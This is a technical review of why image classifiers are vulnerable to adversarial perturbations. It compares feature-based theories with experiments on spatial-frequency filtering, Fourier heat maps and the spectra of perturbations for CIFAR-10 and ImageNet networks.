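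### Whether there is anything in the photograph to find

In the patch model, the non-robust feature is in the input before anyone trains a network. Inputs in the sparse coding model contain no such feature. Allen-Zhu and Li write that the dense directions "do not exist in the original data", meaning that no input looks like a mixture of all the elements. If photographs are like this, no filter or mask could isolate a non-robust part of them, because the weakness appears only when a network adds up the traces in its weights.

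Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the image, and under that definition the difference is smaller. One such function measures how far an input points along the dense direction. It counts as a useful non-robust feature because it correlates with the label and a tiny perturbation can reverse it. But it is a sum over the same strong elements that a robust network uses, and no image contains it as a separate ingredient.

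This also means the relabelling experiment, in which networks learned from images that looked mislabelled, fits both models. In the sparse coding model, an attack adds the dense direction that favours the new label. A network trained on the altered images can learn that direction, which still correlates with the correct labels of ordinary images. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest something similar in a footnote.

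### The evidence from CIFAR-10

To test the theory on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34, a common image network. They then froze its lower layers, reset the others to random weights, and trained those first in the standard way and then adversarially. This let them compare the same neuron before and after adversarial training. They report that the correlation between its weights before and after was typically at least 0.8, while the correlation of either set with the random starting weights was typically at most 0.2. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to more than 42%.

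This supports the claim that adversarial training mostly adjusts existing features, but less strongly than it may appear from the numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the final stage as soon as the network matched the accuracy of the original adversarially trained one, because longer training can change individual neurons too much. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the weights can change considerably, since 36% of the new weights' squared length can be perpendicular to the old weights.

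They also visualized what individual neurons respond to by starting from a random image and adjusting it over 2,000 steps to increase one neuron's response. In one example from a deep layer, the picture shows a car mixed with other patterns after standard training and a much cleaner car after adversarial training. Similarly, perturbations against a standard network look like dense noise, while those against an adversarially trained network resemble parts of real images.

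To check this impression, Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt the perturbations from the features of adversarially trained networks, using as few features as possible. Perturbations against standard networks needed more features, as the theory predicts. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because a gradient attack builds its perturbation from the first-layer weights of the network it targets. We therefore expect the features of an adversarially trained network to suit attacks on that network particularly well.

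### What noise-like perturbations imply about frequency

A perturbation can look like noise without consisting mainly of high frequencies. Smooth blotches in random places also look like noise, and so does a sum of many unrelated edges. A noisy appearance suggests only that the perturbation has no large recognisable structure.

The sparse coding model does allow a rough prediction of the perturbation's spatial frequencies. If the dictionary has as many elements as the image has numbers, and the mixture contains them in equal amounts with random signs, then the mixture has the same energy on average at every spatial frequency, whatever the individual elements look like. In a 32 × 32 image, about three-quarters of the gratings have at least 8 cycles in the horizontal or vertical direction, so about three-quarters of the energy would be at these higher frequencies. A photograph's power falls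 steeply with frequency, so the perturbation would look rich in fine detail by comparison, even though the network has no preference for such detail.

The prediction depends on the dictionary. If all its elements were smooth, any mixture of them would be smooth too. Only a measured perturbation spectrum can distinguish this case from others, and even a spectrum with a lot of high-frequency energy wouldn't show that photographs contain high-frequency non-robust features.

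### Networks that store more features than they have neurons

Another line of work finds a weakness in how networks store features. In superposition, features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects. Allen-Zhu and Li's model has enough room for all its elements to be orthogonal, so overlap caused by a lack of room is a separate source of weakness from the dense mixtures that gradient descent learns.

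In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations look like "unstructured high-frequency noise" because the attacker disturbs many unrelated features at once. That would explain the lack of structure, but not the high frequencies.

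*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the same kind of network to show which features disappear. Its artificial data has 30 features scaled up by a factor of 6 and 70 scaled down to a fifth. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while standard training dropped no features at two of those levels. The setup makes this outcome likely, because the attack budget works out to about 1 while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, and failing to reconstruct a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a strong one. The experiment shows that adversarial training can discard features an attacker can overwhelm, but it can't show that photographs contain such features, since the weak ones here were built into the data.

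In larger networks, adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated this number with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into recurring patterns. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the estimate by up to 50% in early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in deep ones. Across their experiments, small networks and hard tasks tended to lose features, while large networks and easy tasks gained them. The estimates depend on how well the autoencoder works, but they are evidence against a general rule that robust networks store fewer features.

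Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlaps predict an attack's effects. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. From the final weights alone, they predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The predictions correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but at only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary for vulnerability. On their account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it.

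### Attacks that use no feature of the data

Some attacks seem to fit neither the patch model nor dense mixtures. Crawford and colleagues use "adversarial bugs" to mean attacks that barely affect other networks with the same architecture and training. They built a set of images to fool one network but not the others, and tested it in two ways.

First, they relabelled the images and trained new networks on them. Accuracy on the original test set was 11.3% with random new labels and 7.8% with the harsher scheme, so the networks learned essentially nothing about the real classes from these images. Second, they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. This returned about 86% of the images to their correct class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

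Crawford and colleagues then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly. At a budget of 3/255, it reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks from about 40% to 16%. But changing the features that networks share still took an average ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training therefore does more than remove quirks of a single network.

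The distinction between bugs and shared features can't be used to tell the patch model from feature purification. Dense mixtures point in the same direction in every network, so an attack on them would transfer between networks and would count as using features of the data under Crawford and colleagues' test.

### Observations that could tell the two models apart

A better test is to remove the suspected non-robust component from the training images and then train a standard network. The network should be hard to attack under the patch model, because only robust features are left, whereas under the sparse coding model new mixtures form from the remaining features. Two existing results somewhat favor the sparse coding model. When Allen-Zhu and Li froze the lower layers at adversarially trained weights and gave the rest standard training, accuracy under attack was still 0%. When Crawford and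 colleagues trained a network on the "robust" dataset, non-robust features came back. Neither result is decisive, because the frozen layers and the "robust" images may still carry some weak evidence.

The models also differ in how much a standard network has learned about the robust features before adversarial training. In the patch model it has learned almost nothing about them, whereas in feature purification it has already learned most of them. Li and Li's own results fit feature purification better on this point, since their standard networks recognised many of the "robust" images.

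Researchers could also compare attacked images with genuine images of the target class. The attack in Li and Li's simulation makes the other class's feature only slightly stronger than it is in genuine inputs. In the numerical example above, the attack shifts the mixture's response 20 times as much as an unaltered input does. An attack on dense mixtures should therefore produce activity that genuine images don't. Gorton and Lewis found something like this in the last stage of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, where their sparse autoencoder detected an average of 126 active features for unaltered images and 351 under a multi-step attack. The average was only 128 under a single-step attack, so not all adversarial examples show the increase.

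The strongest evidence for the patch model would be a component of unaltered photographs that is weaker than the budget but identifies the class by itself, because the sparse coding model has no such component. High-pass filtering is an obvious way to look for one, but it also keeps the sharp edges of strong features, which could identify the class under either model.

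## Classifying images from their high frequencies alone

If fine detail is the non-robust component of a photograph, a network should be able to recognise the class from fine detail alone, and that detail should be weak enough for an attacker to overwrite within the allowed perturbation size. Several groups have tested the first condition by filtering images, and arithmetic gives a rough check of the second.

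### Training on what a filter leaves

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs filtered in the same way. After severe high-pass filtering the images look blank, but the networks still classified more than 50% of them correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%. After severe low-pass filtering, which leaves only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%, so each end of the spectrum is predictive on its own. As the filters became more severe, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

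The width of a filter is the side of the square of frequencies it keeps. An unfiltered spectrum is 224 wide for ImageNet and 32 wide for CIFAR-10. For four milder filters, Yin and colleagues give exact widths and accuracies:

| Dataset | Filter | Width | Share of gratings kept | Accuracy | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Low-pass | 45 | 4% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | High-pass | 223 | 99% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
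| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass | 15 | 22% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | High-pass | 31 | 94% | 93.8% | 96.3% |

The two high-pass rows provide little information about fine detail, because a square of width 223 in a spectrum of width 224 leaves out only one row and one column. These hold the mean brightness and the exactly horizontal and vertical gratings. The low-pass rows are more informative. They show that removing 96% of the gratings, including everything finer than 22 cycles in either direction, can lower an ImageNet network's accuracy by only about five points.

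The 50% result is the one that matters for the patch model, and it has held up. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, needed a baseline for a study of AI-generated training images, so they trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 real photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. It reached 73.0% on unfiltered images, 64.5% on low-pass images and 51.6% on high-pass ones. (The paper prints the two cutoffs under the wrong filters. If they are simply swapped, the high-pass images keep the top fifth of the frequency range and the low-pass images the bottom fifth.)

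They also passed the training photographs through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds a close copy, then trained networks on the copies and tested the networks on real photographs. With three different autoencoders, high-pass accuracy dropped to about 37%, while low-pass accuracy dropped by less than two points. So fine detail does contain evidence of an image's class, but imperfect copying is enough to spoil much of it.

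Deleting the low frequencies is a fairly easy test, because nothing is left to compete with the fine detail. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a harder one on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The experiment replaces the unwanted band with the same band from a randomly chosen training image. A network that relies on high frequencies then has to find faint evidence beneath strong, irrelevant content, which is closer to the situation in an ordinary photograph. A ResNet-18 could fit the training images from either band, but the networks that had to rely on high frequencies generalised poorly to new images, and the ones that relied on low frequencies did better.

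The usefulness of fine detail also depends on the task. In *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026), a ResNet-18 had to distinguish closely related categories in images 518 pixels wide. Its accuracy declined gradually as high-pass filtering became stronger but collapsed under strong low-pass filtering, the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found something similar for tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces, where the class depends on texture and there is often no object to outline. They removed frequencies from the training and test images a little at a time and retrained a network from scratch at each step. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, not much more than the variation between runs, but a CIFAR-10 network still loses no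 accuracy when it is trained and tested without the lowest frequencies, up to about 2.5 cycles across the image.

None of these results show that the networks rely on texture, since a high-pass photograph also keeps sharp but faint outlines, which a network could be using instead.

### What a normally trained network does with fine detail

A network trained only on fine detail has to use it, but a network given the whole image may not. The best-known evidence on whether it does comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split each CIFAR-10 image in two by taking the Fourier transform of each colour channel and putting every component within a distance r of the zero frequency into a low-frequency part and the rest into a high-frequency part. Transforming each part back gives two images that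 add up to the original.

With r = 12, the low-frequency image looks almost the same as the original to a person, while the high-frequency image is barely recognisable. Wang and colleagues show eight test images for which a normally trained ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency image correctly but got the low-frequency image wrong.

The eight images were selected to make this point, so they show that it can happen but not how often. Other measurements suggest that a normal network usually can't classify images from fine detail alone. *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency* reports one such test on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

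In this 2020 paper, a normally trained network classified 71.4% of unfiltered images correctly and 59% to 66% of low-pass images at one blur setting, but only 2% to 6% of the matching high-pass images. A CIFAR-10 network with filtered images added to its training data scored 62% to 91% on high-pass images, depending on the filter. The high frequencies therefore contained useful class information, but the network needed training to use it without the rest of the image.

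Object detection falls in between. Wang and colleagues took a detector trained on ordinary photographs and split its test images at r = 128. Its mean average precision was 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. They also tested whether the network was just responding to noise by splitting images with singular value decomposition, a standard denoising method, instead of the Fourier transform. Far fewer images then behaved like the eight examples, so they concluded that the network was using more than random noise.

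Şirin and colleagues measured how much normally trained networks depend on each frequency by removing one narrow band at a time from the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. On the texture datasets, most of the accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies, even though their retraining experiment had shown that the higher ones were more useful. A mild Gaussian blur hardly affected these networks. On CIFAR-10, the contributions were more evenly spread but still came mostly from lower frequencies.

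This result fits poorly with the analogy between non-robust features and fine texture. In the patch model, a classifier from standard training relies more on the non-robust feature because that feature is dense. On tissue slides and fabrics, the networks relied more on coarse content such as shading, although these images are covered in fine, informative patterns and the analogy should hold most clearly for them.

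### Which frequencies come first

Wang and colleagues also studied the order in which a network learns frequencies. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and repeatedly tested it on low-frequency versions of its training images. After one epoch, it already classified about 40% of the images correctly at r = 4, which leaves only a coarse blur. They take this as evidence that a network learns low frequencies first and high frequencies later, which improves its training accuracy.

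For comparison, the network was also trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. It took 300 epochs to reach a similar training accuracy and barely recognised the r = 4 images at any point. The early preference for coarse content therefore depends on a real connection between that content and the labels.

To explain the preference, they trained networks on one part of each image and tested them on complete images:

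| Radius r | Trained on low-frequency part | Trained on high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks reached accuracies of 94% to 99% on their training images. Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise much better, so learning them first reduces the loss fastest.

The 10% accuracy in the right-hand column is chance level, but it is compatible with Yin and colleagues' result because the two experiments measure different things. Yin and colleagues filtered the test images too, whereas here the networks had to classify complete images. If power falls as 1/f², the part beyond r = 12 holds only about an eighth of the variance in a CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on that part is then tested on images made up mostly of content it has never seen, while a network trained on the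 low-frequency part is tested on images that differ little from its training images. The table shows how well each network classifies images when the missing frequencies are restored, which is a poor measure of how predictive each part is.

*Hypernym Bias* (2025) found no sign that larger networks learn low frequencies first. It tested how well two networks recognised heavily blurred images early and late in training, using a ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195 and a vision transformer at epochs 5 and 140. Neither network depended more on low frequencies early than late. This is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues if the early reliance on low frequencies is brief, because they saw it after one epoch and the later comparison starts at epoch 5 or 10.

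### How large the fine detail is

So fine detail is predictive on its own, although normal networks rely on it less than the patch model suggests. The other condition is that fine detail should be small compared with the budget. We estimate its size below from the 1/f² law, using our own rough arithmetic for an idealised photograph, not measurements.

Take a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25. Its difference from a uniform grey has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × 224 = 56. The frequencies from 1 to 112 cycles span 6.8 octaves, an octave being a range over which frequency doubles. Each octave has four times as many gratings as the one below it, and each grating has a quarter of the energy, so all octaves have the same total energy. The length of each is therefore

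56 / √6.8 ≈ 21.

The relabelling experiment on Restricted ImageNet used an ℓ2 budget of 3. An attacker would need about seven times that to delete any one octave of spatial frequency, and the finest octave is no easier to delete than the coarsest. The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is also too small, because it lets each pixel change by at most 4 brightness levels, while deleting an octave typically changes a pixel by about 24.

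A single grating is much weaker than a whole octave. Dividing an octave's energy among its gratings gives each one a typical strength of about 10/f, where f is its frequency in cycles per image. That is 10 at one cycle, 0.6 at 16 and 0.09 at 112. The strength falls below the budget of 3 between three and four cycles, so only 36 of the 50,175 gratings exceed it. An attacker could cancel any one of the others.

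Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter keeps a square of the frequencies that are highest in both directions, where gratings are faintest. By the same rough estimate, the whole filtered image has a length below 3 only when the square is narrower than about 40 of the 224 frequencies. If a network can still recognise images through a filter that narrow, photographs contain a component that predicts the class and that an attacker could erase completely. Resizing and compression often leave real photographs with less energy at the finest scales than the power law implies, so a somewhat wider square might also keep the length below 3.

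Wang and colleagues argue that no network can be both accurate and robust on an image like their eight if the perturbation budget exceeds the distance between the image and its low-frequency part. By the estimate above, that distance is about 2.8 for a grey CIFAR-10 image with the same brightness variation and r = 12, and it is larger in colour. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so their argument doesn't apply to ordinary attacks.

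### Many weak directions together

An attacker can reverse the evidence in an octave without deleting the octave. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) searched for non-robust linear features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, the independent patterns along which the images vary. Each vector's robustness is its singular value, or how much real images vary along it, so the singular values are a measured counterpart of the 10/f estimate.

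High-frequency patterns were less robust, which agrees with the estimate in direction. They were also less useful, and no single pattern was both clearly useful and clearly non-robust. But when Goh added up all the patterns below a certain robustness, each with the sign that matched the label, the sum was a useful non-robust feature. The weak coordinates in Tsipras and colleagues' model combine in the same way.

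The sum is easy to reverse because each grating is only weakly correlated with the label. The octave from 16 to 32 cycles contains about 2,400 gratings. Suppose there are two classes, and each grating has a correlation of just 0.01 with the label, which is enough to guess correctly 50.4% of the time. If the gratings are otherwise independent, the best equal-weight combination has a correlation of about 0.49 and gives the right label about 71% of the time. A perturbation of length 0.2 can cancel that correlation by shifting each grating very slightly in the right direction. Deleting the octave would take a perturbation a hundred times as long.

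The same calculation for the octave from 2 to 4 cycles, with the same overall correlation of 0.49, gives a length of about 1.6. Reversing coarse evidence therefore takes eight times the length needed to reverse equally useful evidence at eight times the frequency, but a budget of 3 is enough for both. On this estimate, fragility increases gradually with frequency, and no cutoff separates robust frequencies from non-robust ones.

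Goh also found a second way to build a useful non-robust feature, by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile one that carries no information about the class. The mixture meets the definition because it correlates with the label and is easy to reverse. A network's sensitivity to high frequencies could come from mixtures like this. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows such features but argue that their harsher relabelling experiment shows they can't be the full explanation. If only the fragile part had been reversed, the new network would have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong class and would have failed on ordinary test images.

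### The density assumption

We can also apply the patch model's density assumption to frequencies. Li and Li need the sum of strength^τ, with τ at least 3, to be much larger for the non-robust features than for the robust ones. The number of gratings in an octave grows as f², and the strength of each falls as 1/f, so the sum of strength^τ over an octave scales as

f² × f^(−τ) = f^(2−τ).

With τ = 0 the sum just counts gratings, and fine detail dominates. With τ = 2 it measures energy, and all octaves are equal. With τ = 3 every octave contributes half as much as the one below it. For the 224 × 224 image, we can call the 36 gratings above the budget of 3 robust and the rest non-robust:

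| τ | Share of the sum from the 36 strong gratings | Share from the other 50,139 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 99.93% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |

The strong gratings outweigh all the others by about four to one at τ = 3, and by even more at larger values of τ. The assumption therefore fails if the model's two kinds of feature are low and high frequencies. Standard training should then learn the coarse, robust features first, according to the model's growth rule. Wang and colleagues observed this order, but Li and Li prove the opposite order for their artificial data.

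This conclusion doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation. Gratings extend across the whole image, unlike the model's features, but small local patterns follow the same scaling because they also become more numerous as f² and fainter as 1/f. The power law doesn't have to hold exactly either. For fine detail to outweigh coarse detail at τ = 3, power would have to fall more slowly than about 1/f^1.3, and in photographs it usually falls at close to 1/f². However, the calculation treats all of an image's content as equally informative. The balance could shift toward fine detail if the class evidence were concentrated there, as it may be for fabrics or tissue slides.

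A more serious objection is that practical networks don't work with raw strengths. Unlike Li and Li's two-layer network, most image networks of the kind in these experiments use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses to a standard variance. A filter that responds only to faint, fine patterns then produces values as large as one that responds to strong, coarse patterns. If the rescaling were complete, the comparison would move towards the τ = 0 row, where fine detail dominates.

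Wang and colleagues proposed much the same role for batch normalisation, and their experiments give some support for it. Networks with batch normalisation picked up more information from both the low and the high frequencies than networks without it. When the networks were trained on low-frequency images alone, batch normalisation no longer consistently improved accuracy. It sped up training least at r = 4, where the images contain the narrowest range of frequencies and the least difference in strength to even out.

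## Frequency sensitivity before and after adversarial training

The filtering experiments deleted part of each photograph. Yin and colleagues instead added a single wave to each photograph and measured the network's error rate. They repeated this for one spatial frequency after another and plotted the error rates in what they call a Fourier heat map.

### One wave at a time

For each point on the map, Yin and colleagues scale a single grating to a fixed ℓ2 length. They randomly add it to or subtract it from each colour channel of a test image, and record the network's error rate over many images. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map and the highest at the edges. Because the grating doesn't depend on the image or the network, the map measures robustness to an arbitrary disturbance at each frequency, not to an adversarial attack.

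The CIFAR-10 experiment used waves of length 4 and 1,000 test images. The standard network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. The adversarially trained network was far more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest. A third network, trained on images with random Gaussian noise, showed the same pattern.

A wave of length 4 in a single colour channel shifts pixels by up to about 45 brightness levels, and its length is eight times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the whole image. A network can therefore do badly on the heat map at a frequency where a perturbation within the budget would have little effect.

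Fixing the perturbation's length also doesn't make the test equally difficult at every frequency. By the same rough 1/f² arithmetic as before, a grating in a grey CIFAR-10 image has a typical strength of about 1.9/f. The added wave is about twice as strong as the image's own grating at 1 cycle, but about 34 times as strong at 16 cycles. The standard network may have trouble with high frequencies partly because its training images contained nothing like these waves. The comparison between networks is more reliable, because both are tested on the same waves.

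The ImageNet maps cover frequencies up to 31 cycles, with waves of norm 15.7. The standard network was again fragile at all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves cut its accuracy below 30%. At norm 24, some cut it below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. Training with Gaussian noise had much the same effect as on CIFAR-10. These maps don't include an adversarially trained network.

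Yin and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10 result with random noise confined to a band of frequencies and scaled to length 8. When the noise covered only the 3 × 3 square of lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better. Heat maps are still a common diagnostic. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), for example, uses them to compare heavily pruned CIFAR-10 networks.

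### Fog, contrast and noise

If adversarial training makes models more resistant to high-frequency changes but less resistant to low-frequency ones, the same pattern should appear with common image corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with common types of corruption at five levels of severity. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Blurring mostly changes the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low ones.

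| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 83.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |

The gains on noise and blur are large. The losses are harder to compare, because the adversarially trained network starts nine points lower on unaltered images. Relative to accuracy on those images, it loses about 10 points when contrast is reduced, while the standard network loses 14. Only fog lowers its accuracy clearly more, by about 15 points compared with 6. On CIFAR-10, the evidence for a new weakness at low frequencies therefore comes mainly from fog and from the tests with artificial waves and noise.

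The effect is clearer on larger photographs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 25 ImageNet classes. On unaltered images, the standard network scored 84.6% and the adversarially trained one 81.8%. The scores fell to 44.6% and 13.7% with mild fog, and to 40.9% and 18.5% with mildly reduced contrast.

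However, frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues built random noise with the same average spectrum as fog and trained a network on images containing it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising images in fog. In the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a standard network. Two disturbances can therefore have the same average spectrum and affect a network differently. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much, but not low ones, because most of the content of photographs is at low frequencies.

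Another noise experiment seems to contradict the heat maps, because it suggests that adversarial training makes networks sensitive to more frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, showed grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs to 14 people and 76 networks. They added noise to one octave at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. For people, the harmful noise fell within a band about one octave wide. For the networks, the band was 2.3 to 5.98 octaves wide, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in the budget used for adversarial training, the more robust networks had wider bands.

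One possible reason for the disagreement is the contrast of the photographs, which Subramanian and colleagues cut to 20% so that the noise wouldn't exceed the range of pixel values. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks do poorly on low-contrast images, as the figures above show, and when a network is already close to failing, little noise in any octave is enough to make it fail. Subramanian and colleagues also report that the networks' bands are centred on fairly low frequencies, which agrees with the heat maps.

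### How a flat spectrum can also be high-frequency

The experimenter picks the waves used in a heat map. To find out which frequencies an attacker uses, Yin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on every test image, kept the perturbations that caused an error, and averaged the strength of each wave across those perturbations.

The adversarially trained network's perturbations had a spectrum resembling that of natural images, with most of the energy at low frequencies. The paper's figure caption describes the standard network's perturbations as "uniformly distributed across frequency components", while the paper's text describes them as more concentrated in high frequencies, "relative to the statistics of natural images".

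Both descriptions are correct because they use different standards of comparison. The table compares a flat spectrum with one that falls as 1/f², like a photograph's, and gives the change in energy from 1 to 16 cycles per image.

| What is measured | Flat spectrum | 1/f² spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of one grating | Unchanged | Falls to 1/256 |
| Total energy of all gratings in a ring one cycle wide | Rises 16 times | Falls to 1/16 |
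| Energy compared with a photograph's at the same frequency | Rises 256 times | Unchanged |

The second row differs from the first because the number of gratings grows with frequency. The third row differs because photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation with a flat spectrum changes only their fine detail much. For example, if such a perturbation shifts every pixel of a grey CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, each grating in it has a strength of about 0.03. That is less than 2% of the strength of the image's own grating at 1 cycle and about a quarter of the strength of its grating at 16 cycles.

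Other researchers have used the second and third yardsticks, which explains some apparent disagreements. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest, and summed its energy within each frequency ring. On CIFAR-10, this energy peaked at high frequencies for standard networks and at low frequencies for adversarially trained ones. A flat spectrum would also peak at high frequencies by this measure. On other datasets, the peak for standard networks lies elsewhere. They also found that perturbation spectra closely match gradient spectra, as expected, since projected gradient descent follows the gradient. A perturbation spectrum therefore mostly measures the network, and it doesn't show which frequencies in photographs identify the class.

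*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the third measure, which divides the change at each frequency by the image's original strength at that frequency. By this measure, all four attacks tested on a standard CIFAR-10 network changed mostly middle and high frequencies, but so would any perturbation with a flat spectrum.

They also offer a mathematical reason for attackers to prefer high frequencies. The sum of all the pixel changes, each counted as positive, is at least as large as the change in the lowest frequency component, so changing that component has a minimum cost. But the same inequality holds for every other frequency:

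Σ |δᵢ| ≥ |Σ δᵢ e^(−2πjki/d)| for every k,

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i, d is the number of pixels, k is the frequency and j is the square root of −1. The cost doesn't depend on k, so the inequality gives an attacker no reason to avoid low frequencies.

### Which part of a perturbation does the damage

A perturbation might contain energy at some frequencies that has no effect on the network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested for this by swapping bands between CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions. In a standard ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the attacked images caused most of the errors. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the low and middle frequencies did. (Transformers, which have a different architecture, depend on frequency differently.)

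Chen and colleagues also low-pass filtered the attacked images. For standard convolutional networks, accuracy first rose as the filter let more frequencies through, peaked at about 40%, and then fell to zero. The peak shows that on many images, the low-frequency part of an ordinary perturbation isn't enough to fool the network. But these attacks weren't designed to get past a filter, so the result doesn't show that one would protect the network against attacks that concentrate on low frequencies.

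Results for adversarially trained networks agree well. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) found in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* that attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-20 changed mainly low frequencies, even though the attack started from a random perturbation, which has a flat spectrum. When they kept only the central 16 × 16 square of frequencies, a quarter of the total, the network's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%, so it was hardly using the other three-quarters.

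A classifier isn't necessarily robust just because theHF content of its adversarial perturbations is low, though. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal values of a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Adversarial perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency energy, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but it still needed adversarial training to compete with robust networks on larger perturbations. Insensitivity to high frequencies probably accounts for only part of what adversarial training achieves.

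### Spectra of robust and non-robust counterparts

Wang, Yang and colleagues also measured the spectra of "robust" and "non-robust" images, which they made from the CIFAR-10 test set by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. They took the Fourier transform of the change made to each random starting image. The changes were mostly at low frequencies with an adversarially trained network and mostly at middle frequencies with a standard one.

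This result is more direct evidence about non-robust features than an ordinary perturbation spectrum. Only the change to the images can carry evidence about the class, and it must carry a lot, since networks trained on the "non-robust" images classify ordinary ones well. The middle frequencies may not supply all of this evidence, because weaker changes at other frequencies could also be informative. But the result fits poorly with the idea that non-robust features are the finest detail. In a CIFAR-10 image, a wave in the middle of the frequency range has 8 cycles across the image, so each stripe is a sixteenth of the image's width.

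Wang, Yang and colleagues also removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and measured how much each network's score for the image's class fell. The lowest frequency mattered most for every network. Adversarial training shifted most of the remaining importance to the low frequencies, leaving almost none for the middle and high ones.

### Images that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images from noise rather than from photographs, using 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. They set each pixel value to a random number between 0 and 1, then adjusted the image along the gradient until the network's probability for a given class exceeded 90%.

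For standard networks, the finished images had a flat spectrum and looked like noise. As robustness increased, the spectrum became steeper and moved towards the 1/f² spectrum of photographs, but even the most robust networks didn't reach it. For a few classes, the images from those networks showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

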